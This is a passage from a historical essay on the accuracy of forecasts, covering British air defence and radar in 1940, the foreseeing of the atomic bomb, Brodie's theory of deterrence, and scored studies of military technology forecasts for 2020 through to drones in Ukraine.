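Radar could not have done the job alone. Dowding, who took charge of Fighter Command in 1936, built an organization around it. The aviation writer Derek Wood explained how it worked in a talk that appears in Probert and Cox (1991), *The Battle Re-Thought*:

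1. A coastal radar station picked up a raid forming over France and telephoned its range, position and height to a "filter room" at Fighter Command's headquarters.
2. Staff there compared reports from different stations, removed false tracks and gave the raid a number.
3. The cleaned-up track went to regional groups and to the smaller sectors below them. All of them used the same map grid.
4. Once the raid crossed the coast, where there was no radar coverage, some 30,000 members of the Observer Corps followed it by sight and sound.
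5. The group decided which sectors should send up fighters, and a sector controller guided them by radio until their leader saw the enemy.

Much of Britain's air defence system in 1940 was older than radar. General Ashmore had run London's defences in 1918 with gridded maps and a standard way of reporting aircraft. Combining his kind of network with radar was arguably the decisive factor in the daylight battles of 1940. The German fighter commander Adolf Galland said after the war that the system had come as a bitter surprise and that the Germans had nothing like it.

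Many bombers still reached their targets by day. But Baldwin had considered a single raid, and a bombing campaign needs many. If a force loses a tenth of its aircraft in each raid, nine bombers in ten get through each time, but only about 35% of the force is left after ten raids (0.9¹⁰). The defenders only had to make losses too high for daylight raids to continue. This reasoning fails if one bomber can destroy a city, as became possible with nuclear weapons.

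Baldwin's argument held for longer at night. The system could bring a fighter to within a few miles of a bomber, but in the dark neither the pilot nor observers on the ground could usually see it. From September 1940 the Germans turned increasingly to night bombing, and they lost few aircraft until the spring of 1941, when the RAF had more fighters with their own radar and ground stations that could follow raids inland. Airminded's *It's that quote again*, by the historian Brett Holman, cites a newspaper of February 1941 that misquoted Baldwin as saying "the night bomber" would always get through, which would have been correct for most of the Blitz.

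This case counts against the view that structural arguments last. Baldwin's argument was very general, yet within a few years there was a practical way around it. Unlike Bloch's, it held only as long as nobody solved one specific problem.

Secrecy then kept the public from correcting the forecast. In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by now Prime Minister, whether better defences had made his earlier statement untrue. Baldwin replied that there had been "valuable progress" but that he could not disclose it (Hansard, *Air Defence*). Holman finds that newspapers treated the earlier statement as near-orthodoxy until 1938.

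### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

A good defence of the forecasters is that fear of bombing helped to produce the measures that proved them wrong. Jordan traces Britain's air defences back to 1922, when the feared enemy was France. In August 1934 the physicist Frederick Lindemann wrote to *The Times* that nothing could yet stop the bombers, but that it was defeatist to assume nothing ever would. Bawdsey Radar's *August 2024* (2024), from the museum at the former research station, credits fear of bombing with the spending that led to radar. Baldwin deserves less credit, since his own conclusion pointed towards more bombers or disarmament, while radar came from people who shared his fear but thought the problem might be soluble.

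The same defence applies to casualties. The government planned evacuation and handed out shelters because it expected mass deaths. Children, whom it had tried hardest to evacuate, went to hospital with air-raid injuries at less than half the rate of women under 65.

During raids on South London in December 1940, only about half the people with a shelter close by used it. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that if all of them had done so, deaths and serious injuries from a common type of bomb would have halved. This implies that they would have been about 50% higher if nobody had taken shelter. Raising Titmuss's 15 to 20 casualties a ton by half gives 22 to 30, and the figure would be rather higher if nobody had left the city. These are rough figures from a few boroughs, but they suggest that protection explains perhaps a third of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Most of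 the rest came from poor statistics, so it cannot be credited to the warnings.

It is harder to say whether the warnings also prevented panic. Titmuss thought that evacuation and shelters helped prevent it, because people who knew they could leave found it easier to stay. Holman quotes a newspaper writer who suggested in 1942 that Baldwin's pessimism had itself helped, because the raids turned out less terrible than people had expected.

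But the fear of panic also did harm. The government was reluctant to provide deep shelters because ministers worried that people would refuse to leave them. When the Blitz began in September 1940, Londoners occupied the Underground stations without permission, and the government gave way.

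## The atomic bomb before and after its invention

In June 1937, while Britain was secretly building its first radar stations, a United States government committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a survey of the inventions most likely to change American life. William Ogburn, the sociologist who directed the work, had already run a large study of social trends for President Hoover, as *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) notes. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the survey ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise.

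### Thirteen inventions already in view

The committee measured how long past inventions had taken to spread, rather than trying to imagine new devices. It used 19 inventions from 1888 to 1913 that had been voted the most useful. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper account of the survey, gives the averages as 24 years from the first working model or patent to practical use, 14 more to commercial success and another 12 to important use, for a total of 50 years. If the same lag held in future, most of the inventions that would matter by the 1960s already existed as patents or models, and a careful observer could find them.

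The committee recommended 13 inventions for immediate study: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft capable of steep flight, and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in trays of nutrient solution).

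It was a good list. At least six of the thirteen inventions became about as important as the committee expected, including television, plastics and air conditioning. The committee also sensibly asked whether farm workers displaced by the cotton picker would crowd into northern and western cities. In 1944 a Mississippi plantation harvested the first commercial crop grown entirely by machine, though Time's *Cotton Milestone* still called the change "more evolutionary than revolutionary". By about 1970 machines picked nearly all American cotton and millions of Black southerners had moved to the cities, partly for this reason. Facsimile did worse. In a 1947 article quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn admitted that nobody knew how much use there would be for newspapers sent into the home by radio when printed ones were so cheap.

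Later writers often fault the survey for missing atomic energy, radar, jet engines and antibiotics. None of these is on its list of thirteen inventions, but that list includes only what the committee wanted people to study at once, so the rest of the 450,000-word survey may still cover them. Atomic energy was in the news by then. Science News' *May Yet Tap Atom's Energy, Yale Scientist Declares* (1937) appeared two months before the survey.

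Some of these four inventions were more visible than others in 1937. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in 1930 and first ran one in April 1937. A committee looking for existing inventions could have found both. Radar existed, but armed forces were keeping it secret. There was no atomic energy device to find, because nobody yet knew that a uranium nucleus could split.

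The prediction of a fifty-year lag was wrong too. Penicillin reached large numbers of patients about fifteen years after Fleming's paper, and the atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Allen (1952), in *The Big Change*, thought that the bomb project had done in under five years what might otherwise have taken a generation. The prediction extrapolated from a mostly peaceful period, but governments at war would pay almost anything to shorten the lag.

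### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and it gave people good reason to think that atoms held a great deal of energy. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, credits radioactivity with a leading role in verifying that mass and energy are equivalent. By 1909 the chemist Frederick Soddy was telling general readers that radium gives out vastly more energy than the same weight of coal.

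H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free* (1914) after reading Soddy. In the novel, a scientist learns in 1933 how to make atoms release their energy, aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on the world's cities in a war of the 1950s, and the survivors set up a world government. Wells had evidence that the energy existed but none about how to release it, so he made up an element called Carolinum and bombs that went on exploding for weeks. He correctly predicted that aircraft would carry atomic bombs and that the bombs would leave radioactive ground behind, but he was wrong about how they would work and about the world government.

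In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", a remark that now appears in lists of bad predictions such as The Irish Times' *Future imperfect*. Yet Rutherford had the best evidence in the world. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, while the proton that caused it carried perhaps 250,000. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so only about one proton in a billion scored a hit. To get 17 million electronvolts out, the experimenters had to put in

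10⁹ × 250,000 = 2.5 × 10¹⁴ electronvolts,

which is about 15 million times as much.

Other eminent people agreed with Rutherford. Time quotes Albert Einstein as saying in 1932 that there was "not the slightest indication" that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. The Irish Times gives a longer version of the quotation, which includes his reason that someone would have to shatter atoms at will. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also had doubts, according to Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*.

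Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in London. He knew Wells's novel, and he saw a way round the sum. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Suppose that some element gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. One splitting then causes two, two cause four, and after 80 doublings the number is

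2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴,

roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter supplies only the first neutron.

Rutherford and Szilard agreed about the measurements. Rutherford's calculation was correct for charged particles, but he extended it to every way of transforming atoms. Szilard asked what would have to be true for the calculation not to apply, though he did not know which element, if any, would behave as he needed. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He suspected beryllium and then indium, but neither worked. In December 1938 he told the Admiralty that there was no point in keeping the patent.

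That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin worked out that neutrons were splitting uranium. The evidence had been available since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had made a new, heavier element (Mills and Mills, *The Science Before the War*, 2020). The chemist Ida Noddack suggested at the time that the nucleus might have broken into pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. Hahn and Strassmann were reluctant to believe their own result, which they said contradicted "all previous experiences of nuclear physics".

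Once physicists accepted fission, opinion changed within months. A French team published evidence that a chain reaction was possible, and Szilard, who wanted such results kept from the Germans, helped persuade Einstein to write to Roosevelt. Niels Bohr agreed that a bomb was possible but said it would take "the entire efforts of a nation". This forecast was useful because governments could judge the scale of the effort from it, even though it didn't explain how to build a bomb. Some experts in neighbouring fields doubted the bomb to the end. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman in 1945 that it would never go off, citing his expertise in explosives.

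### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 a committee advising the American government concluded that the bomb's first use should be against Japan, as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory objected in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They wanted to show the weapon to the world in a desert or on a barren island first, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust on which any agreement to control the bomb depended. Nobody can test that claim, but they also made several forecasts about the years after the war.

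The Franck Report predicted that secrecy would protect the United States for no more than a few years, because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and knew enough to retrace the American steps. It argued that hoarding uranium would not help either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was bound to have some, and the old mines in Czechoslovakia were outside Western control. The Soviet Union did get uranium from those mines after the war.

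Franck and colleagues also thought winning an arms race would not make anyone safe. American industry could produce more and better bombs, but a rival who feared falling behind might strike first. They saw no technical defence. If governments failed to agree on international control, the only protection was to scatter cities and factories so widely that no 500 square miles were worth attacking. They argued that the United States had room for this because it covered about six million square miles, but the true figure was nearer three million.

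### Brodie on retaliation

Bernard Brodie, a naval strategist at Yale, took up the same questions a few months after Hiroshima. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) argued that one to ten atomic bombs could destroy any city in the world, so a defence had to stop every one. On 28 August 1944, the best day of Britain's defence against German flying bombs, 97 out of 101 were shot down and four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, they would have been a catastrophe. A defence that stopped each bomb with a probability of 96% would have less than a 2% chance of stopping all of 100 bombs (0.96¹⁰⁰).

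Many of the bomb's makers concluded that it favoured the aggressor. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed its design, called surprise and terror intrinsic to it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this view tacitly assumed the attacker need not fear retaliation. A government that expects to lose its own cities gains little by destroying the enemy's a few hours earlier. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there is one, is enough to deter it. Brodie thought that armed forces, which had so far existed chiefly to win wars, must now exist chiefly to avert them.

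Brodie's argument resembles Bloch's case that war had become suicidal, but Brodie avoided Bloch's mistake. He pointed out that war had long been "impossible" in the sense that no sane government would want it, and that governments had fought anyway. So he argued that deterrence required some bombs to survive the first attack. They would have to be kept in underground stores spread over remote areas, with their own communications and a commander who could act if the capital was destroyed.

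### The hydrogen bomb, the missile and the submarine

Neither Brodie nor the Chicago scientists planned for the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the first one in November 1952. Its explosion equaled 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Brodie had argued that even a fiftyfold increase would matter little for small and medium cities, which one ordinary atomic bomb could already destroy. He also noted that a bomb's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its energy. By this rule, the hydrogen bomb's destructive radius was about eight times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and the area it could destroy was about 63 times as large. Oppenheimer had estimated that the Nagasaki bomb could devastate ten square miles, so the new one could devastate more than 600. That exceeded the 365 square miles of New York, for which Brodie had allowed ten bombs.

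Brodie was right about deterrence, since a country that already stood to lose all its cities had little more to fear from the hydrogen bomb. The new weapon did much more to undermine plans for surviving a war. A test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 spread dangerous fallout over thousands of square miles of the Pacific. Brodie had wanted city people to shelter in the countryside while the army fought on with weapons from caves in the wilderness, and fallout made both much harder. Fallout also weakened the Chicago plan for scattering the population. Franck and colleagues had expected bombs to stay scarce as long as uranium and thorium were the only raw materials. Scarcity would have helped their plan, but by 1960 the United States alone had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons.

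The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile in August 1957. It could travel between continents in about half an hour, too fast to evacuate a city, and nobody could shoot it down. This supported the claim that there was no adequate defence, but it threatened the condition on which Brodie's argument rested, that a country could retaliate after an attack. American bombers stood on a limited number of airfields, and a surprise attack might destroy most of them on the ground. The Chicago scientists' worry that a rival might strike first out of fear also became more serious. Brodie had thought it made relatively little difference which side had more bombs. Once missiles were accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, numbers could matter again, and governments had to set up early warning systems, keep forces on constant alert and strengthen their silos.

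The missile submarine did the most to repair the argument. The first American one went on patrol with nuclear missiles in November 1960, and an attacker could not expect to find it. Brodie had come close to describing it when he wrote that a fleet carrying atomic bombs would make an aggressor hesitate, because it was a "bomb-launching base which cannot be plotted on a map". But he counted it as one more deterrent and doubted that it would be essential. Like Crookes with artificial nitrogen, he had seen what the device would be for, but he underrated it. The submarine was a new combination of parts that engineers already had or were developing, including nuclear reactors, solid-fuel rockets and small warheads.

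Brodie's argument holds as long as a few bombs can ruin a country and the victim of an attack will still have a few left. The hydrogen bomb made ruin more certain, and the submarine made it more likely that some bombs would survive. Baldwin's argument about bombers relied on an unstated premise that radar made false. Brodie stated his conditions, so anyone can see what would overturn his argument, such as a reliable way to track every submarine at once.

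The estimates of timing did less well.

| Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues: rivals overcome the American lead in three or four years | About right. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |
| Franck and colleagues: rivals draw even in eight to ten years | Right for technique, since the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Wrong for numbers, which stayed unequal until the 1970s |
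| Franck and colleagues: a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years | Wrong. It took five weeks |
| Brodie: both sides know how to make bombs within five to ten years | Too slow. It took about three |
| Brodie: rockets with a range of thousands of miles are "still very much in the future" | Vague. The first flew 11 years later |

The Chicago scientists' forecast of the Soviet bomb was more accurate than that of General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project and expected the Russians to need up to twenty years. The scientists reasoned from what Russian physicists already knew. They did not mention spies, who gave Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb and probably saved the Soviet project a year or two. Their worst estimate was about their own project, which was almost ready to test a bomb they expected to take ten years. Army secrecy may explain the error, since it kept most of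 them away from the designers at Los Alamos.

### Forecasts that people forget

Arms Control Wonk's *The Well Read Wonk* (2012) calls Brodie's *The Absolute Weapon* the "most prescient, earliest forecast" of what atomic power would mean for world order. Its *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) acknowledges that Brodie made some incorrect predictions but still says that nobody had been more prescient. People may read Brodie today because he turned out to be right, while equally confident arguments from the same years have been forgotten. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark shows the opposite kind of selection, since it is famous because it was wrong, and few people quote his many correct judgements.

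Some structural arguments of 1945 and 1946 failed. In October 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz told an audience in Washington that man had so far been able to devise a counter-weapon or a defence against every weapon. President Truman told Congress much the same later that month. They based this argument on centuries of military history and named no device or date. Brodie answered that the history was wrong and perhaps irrelevant, because older defences had worked by reducing hits to a number a city could absorb. More than eighty years later, nobody has a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack.

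A more important failure is the forecast that the world had to choose between unity and destruction. *One World or None*, a popular 1946 book by leading scientists, presented this choice in its title. Franck and colleagues, who were a little more moderate, wrote that without an international authority strong enough to prevent war, or at least an agreement barring a nuclear arms race, nations were on a path that "must lead to total mutual destruction". The Yale group had explained that such an agreement would be hard to reach because the closer the world came to having no bombs, the more a government could gain by secretly keeping a few. Governments set up no such authority, the arms race continued until there were some 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and no nuclear war followed. Franck and colleagues had correctly predicted in the same document that secrecy would fail, but they were wrong about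 where this would lead.

Brodie complained in 1946 that advocates of world government argued on an "or else" basis and never asked whether their plan was feasible. But *The Absolute Weapon* has failures of its own. According to Time's review, the book held that a monopoly on the bomb would be more dreadful than an arms race, because only a nation without nuclear rivals could use it with impunity. The United States had that monopoly for four years and did not use the bomb again, though Brodie did allow that Americans were tired of war. He also thought it highly unlikely that a small power would dare to threaten a great neighbour with the bomb, yet France built a nuclear force in the 1960s on largely the opposite theory.

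The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence than it seems, both against the pessimists and for Brodie. At least two rival countries have had the bomb for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been about 2% (0.95⁷⁷), so anyone who expected war within a decade or two was probably wrong about the danger and not just unlucky. But if the risk had been 1% a year, the chance would have been 46%. The record is therefore consistent both with the threat of retaliation having made the world safe and with the world having been lucky despite a 1% risk every year.

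## Military forecasts for 2020, scored

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, so it is fairer to gather forecasts by a fixed rule and score them all. Kott and Perconti (2018), who were chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, did this for land warfare in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found them 76% accurate on average.

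### Eighty-one forecasts

Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report by Michael Vickers, the findings of an army project called Army After Next, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and Ralph Peters's adventure novel *The War in 2020*. They drew 81 statements from these, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided". O'Hanlon's book contributed to 33 of them, far more than any other source.

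The study excluded strategy, purely naval and air technologies, statements too vague to judge, and anything too secret to check in open publications. It also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't cover the weapons most likely to cause a catastrophe. The researchers left out a 1992 study by Andrew Krepinevich because it gave no date, though they thought it prescient.

The scorers also removed caveats. When an author wrote that a device might be possible by 2020 if research went well, the scorers recorded a flat prediction that it would exist. This penalizes a careful forecaster if the device never arrived and gives them too much credit if it did. Partly for this reason, the scorers refused to rank the five sources.

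Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments in all and at least four of each statement. They could give partial credit. Most gave half a point to the prediction of a tilt-rotor combat aircraft, for example. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti did not take an average but chose the prevailing view, with extra weight for those who knew the field best. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had done one of three things:

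- built the system and qualified it through tests, which is level 8 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness
- offered it for sale
- put it into use, even experimentally.

A forecast could count as correct even if nobody had used the device in battle. Kott and Perconti argue that use in battle depends on politics, which they did not want to mix with technology. That is reasonable, but it means that a device one country tested successfully and then put in a warehouse counts as much as one that changed how armies fight.

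The average of 0.76 was the lowest of Kott and Perconti's three measures. By another measure, 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were at least half right. By the most generous, 72 (89%) pointed to areas where researchers had made significant advances and were still at work, although a technology can attract money for decades without being ready. Their 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. That minimum holds only for the definitions they chose, and a test that required the right date, or use in war, would have produced a lower figure.

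Some of the forecasts were also easy, such as the one that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles from their guns since the 1980s, and Israel had sent drones to scout over Lebanon in 1982, nine years before Peters predicted drone scouts in his novel. O'Hanlon also earned points for predicting that some things would not happen. He wrote that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, whereas Peters put one on a flying gunship.

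### Why computers were easier to forecast

Forecasts about information technology, which included sensors, command systems and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87. Those about physical technology, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Thirty-six of the 38 information forecasts were at least half right, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. Kott and Perconti calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. The chance is probably higher than that, because the calculation treats the statements as independent and several describe much the same network of drones and sensors.

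*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar gap in older forecasts. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright asked eight experts to rate them. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener did well on business computers and satellite television, and badly on human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright argues that forecasters could extrapolate in computing because computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

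Kahn and Wiener's forecasts scored about 45% overall. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they expected 90–95%, which would make them hugely overconfident. He also notes that nobody knows how well other informed people would have done with the same list in 1967. Kott and Perconti's study also lacks this baseline.

In a later essay, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) argued that weapons also follow steady trends. He calculated how much kinetic energy weapons from the bows of 1300 to modern tanks could direct at a target in a given time, relative to the weight of the whole system. This figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. When one kind of weapon reached its limits, another took over, so Kott concludes that disruptive inventions keep the trend stable.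 If he is right, a forecaster can extrapolate performance without knowing which invention will deliver it.

Extrapolation is risky because the pace of a trend can change, as it did in the 1830s. The earlier trend implied that the figure would double over the next 60 years, but it rose sixteenfold. Forecasters also cannot infer from a trend which quantity will matter. For example, a small drone carrying a grenade scores poorly on Kott's measure because almost all the damage comes from the explosive.

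### Hit rate and omission

Kott and Perconti did not count omissions, meaning technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of the five sources had predicted. They call this limitation "far more profound" than their other difficulties. They consider an omission just as serious as a false prediction, because an enemy may have the unpredicted weapon.

A small example shows why the hit rate cannot reveal this. Suppose a forecaster lists ten technologies and eight of them arrive. The hit rate is

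8 ÷ 10 = 80%.

Now suppose that twelve new technologies turned out to be important in the same period, and that these eight were among them. The forecaster omitted four, so the share omitted is

4 ÷ 12 = 33%.

The forecaster can raise the hit rate by adding ten safe predictions of minor improvements. If all ten come true, the hit rate becomes 18 out of 20, or 90%, but the list still omits the same four technologies. If one of those four decides a war, the longer list is no more useful than the shorter one.

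Omissions are harder to count than hits because an assessor needs more than the forecaster's list to find them. Someone has to draw up a second list of everything important that happened, and people will disagree about what belongs on it. The same problem arises in judging the 1937 survey's thirteen inventions or a detailed scenario about AI.

### The right technology at the wrong time

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found much lower accuracy. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and those looking eleven years or more ahead succeeded only 14% of the time. These rates are lower mainly because they required the right date. An event had to occur within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event happened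 between 1997 and 2003.

Peters's forecast of drone scouts is correct under Kott and Perconti's rule but fails under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, because the drones came too early. He was writing in 1991 about 2020, a span of 29 years, so the second rule allows a margin of 0.3 × 29 = 8.7 years, and the event had to happen between about 2011 and 2028. Drones were scouting long before 2011. Which rule is better depends on the decision. An army deciding whether to fund research mainly needs to know whether a device is possible, but one deciding when to replace its tanks needs the date. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

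The date rule cannot be the whole explanation. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, applied the same rule to 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, about the same as the 34% for those ten years ahead. For technology alone the rate was 37%. The choice of documents evidently matters a great deal, since forecasts in one NASA report succeeded 68% of the time and those in a 1964 RAND study 16%. The 14% is also a poor comparison for forecasts of 2020 made in the 1990s, because Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers.

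Several of the forecasts Mullins scored concerned the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, which had ceased to exist before anyone could check the forecasts. She recorded these as forecasts that needed more interpretation. That is a sensible way to score a prediction about, say, Soviet output, but it treats the disappearance of a superpower as a problem of definition, when failing to predict it was probably those forecasters' biggest omission.

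### O'Hanlon grades his own work

O'Hanlon wrote his book to argue against the popular 1990s view that a "revolution in military affairs" was about to transform warfare. He divided military technology into 29 areas and predicted how fast each would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a few tens of per cent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously could not attempt. He rated 19 areas moderate, eight high and two revolutionary (computer hardware and computer software).

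In 2018, O'Hanlon reviewed his forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. He gave himself an A-minus because change had mostly been gradual, as he had expected. But he revised ten of his 29 ratings, including all eight that he had called high. He lowered seven of those to moderate: chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communication, laser communication, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons and biological weapons. He raised the eighth, robotics, to revolutionary. He also raised missiles and radar from moderate to high.

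The revised list therefore has 24 areas of moderate change, two of high change and three of revolutionary change. We can use it to calculate a baseline, which Kott and Perconti did not have. A forecaster who knew nothing about military technology and wrote "moderate" for all 29 areas would have been right about 24.

| | O'Hanlon in 2000 | "Moderate" for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that match the revised list | 19 of 29 (66%) | 24 of 29 (83%) |
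| Areas of large change rated above moderate | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Areas wrongly rated above moderate | 7 | 0 |

The lazy forecaster, who predicts no big change in any area, has a higher hit rate than O'Hanlon but is useless because he misses all five areas where one happened. O'Hanlon identified three of the five, though he underrated robotics, and raised seven false alarms. His list is better for most purposes, because looking into seven disappointing technologies would harm a defence ministry less than missing computers.

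O'Hanlon scored his own forecasts two years before the period ended, and he says his three ratings are subjective and imprecise. The seven downgrades still suggest that even a sceptic tended to expect too much of promising research. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists several reasons why people in the American military do the same, including that they tend to underestimate how long projects take and that programme managers competing for money have an incentive to exaggerate.

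O'Hanlon's most reliable forecasts were based on physical limits. Some enthusiasts in the 1990s expected new sensors to make it impossible for submarines to hide. O'Hanlon answered that light and radio waves hardly penetrate more than 100 to 200 metres of water, and that sonar was already a mature technology. Submarines were still hard to find in 2018.

### Surprise by combination

O'Hanlon stresses two misses, robotics and the vulnerability of computer systems. He had looked at technologies one at a time, but drones improved because several technologies advanced together, as small, cheap processors went into existing aircraft. Even 29 areas can be combined into more than 4,000 pairs and groups of three, too many for him to have studied them all.

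The American armed forces also did not behave as O'Hanlon had expected. After the attacks of September 2001, they were hunting small groups of people across several countries, so commanders had urgent reasons to experiment with drones, which could watch for long periods and strike without risking a pilot. By 2018 the Pentagon owned some 20,000 unmanned vehicles, according to O'Hanlon's *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*.

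O'Hanlon correctly predicted that computers would improve enormously, but he did not foresee how carelessly militaries would build them into almost everything, often with commercial software that hackers already knew how to attack. In 2017 an advisory board to the Pentagon reported that it could vouch for the computer security of almost no major American weapon. A retired general told O'Hanlon that the army often did not know where its supplies were during the Gulf War of 1991. The general said it had done much better in Iraq in 2003, but might do much worse in future if an enemy attacked its computers. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most important development of the period.

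The development the forecaster now considers most important did not lower his score, because none of the 29 areas he rated in 2000 covered it. This is an example of omission, since he could have rated every area perfectly and still left it out. His new list for 2040 adds ten areas, including offensive cyber operations, artificial intelligence and satellites.

Other forecasters had foreseen part of this. Peters in 1991 and Vickers in 1996 both described computer viruses that could destroy distant machines, and forecasts about cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.94 in Kott and Perconti's study. So people could describe cyberattack in advance. O'Hanlon could have filled this gap in his list by reading several forecasters together, although he would not have learned from them that his own country's forces would leave themselves so exposed.

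### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a later test of the forecasts for 2020. Three of Kott and Perconti's five sources had predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets, and another had predicted palm-sized drones that would show front-line troops what lay several hundred yards ahead. Baltic Sentinel's *What the West Got Wrong About the Russia-Ukraine War* therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody could have foreseen before 2022 how important drones would be.

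But none of the 81 statements mentions how cheap such drones would be or who would make them. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)* reports that civilians built Ukraine's first drones and that the volunteer group Aerorozvidka used hobby models. In February 2023 Ukrainians began making small drones that carried grenades and sent live video to the pilot. By 2026 about 200 Ukrainian companies were also making ground robots, which carried out some 7,000 missions a month, mostly to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded.

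Almost every part of these weapons already existed. The Center for European Policy Analysis describes how Ukrainian forces used off-the-shelf drones to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop repurposed munitions. The response to jamming also combined existing technologies. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which needs no radio signal, while others use computer vision. The forecasters of the 1990s pictured the right device, but as a product of the defence industry. They did not foresee that toy and phone makers would bring the price down until an army could use drones almost like ammunition.

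Armies can be slow to change even after the surprise. In *NATO Drills Reveal Drone Warfare Could Eliminate Two Battalions in a Day*, Litnarovych relays a Wall Street Journal report on a large NATO exercise in May 2025. The report found that Western forces were still unprepared for fighting dominated by drones, more than three years into the war in Ukraine.

Analysts still disagree about whether drones are the decisive factor in Ukraine. In Marine Corps Times' *Marine veteran creates searchable database of global battles* (2025), Ben Connable, a retired Marine officer who runs the non-profit Battle Research Group, said American policy relied on a "kaleidoscopic exaggeration" of drones' success. He accepts that they are useful but thinks infantry, armour, artillery and manned aircraft still matter. *Lessons That Transfer* (2026), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, cites a growing number of writers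 who warn that new weapons often look more decisive during a war than they do afterwards. It adds that a war between Russia and NATO would differ from the war in Ukraine, with more contested airspace and a greater threat of nuclear escalation.

Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, extends the criticism to how NATO decides what to buy. Good forecasting needs real-world data, and he considers the data on land warfare inadequate. He proposes comparing many battles over a long period, using his group's database, which had more than 600 entries by mid-2025. He has an interest in recommending it, but the criticism is sound. Kott and Perconti's study shows that experts can often predict which devices will exist in twenty years, but it contains no evidence about which of them will win battles. Data on past battles would help with that, though they would reveal little about combinations of devices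 that no army has used.

The evidence from Ukraine may also be disappearing. James Sladden, who leads the group's field research, visited the site of the Battle of Irpin River in August 2022, months after the fighting. He found very little on paper, and orders sent over WhatsApp and Signal were already being lost.

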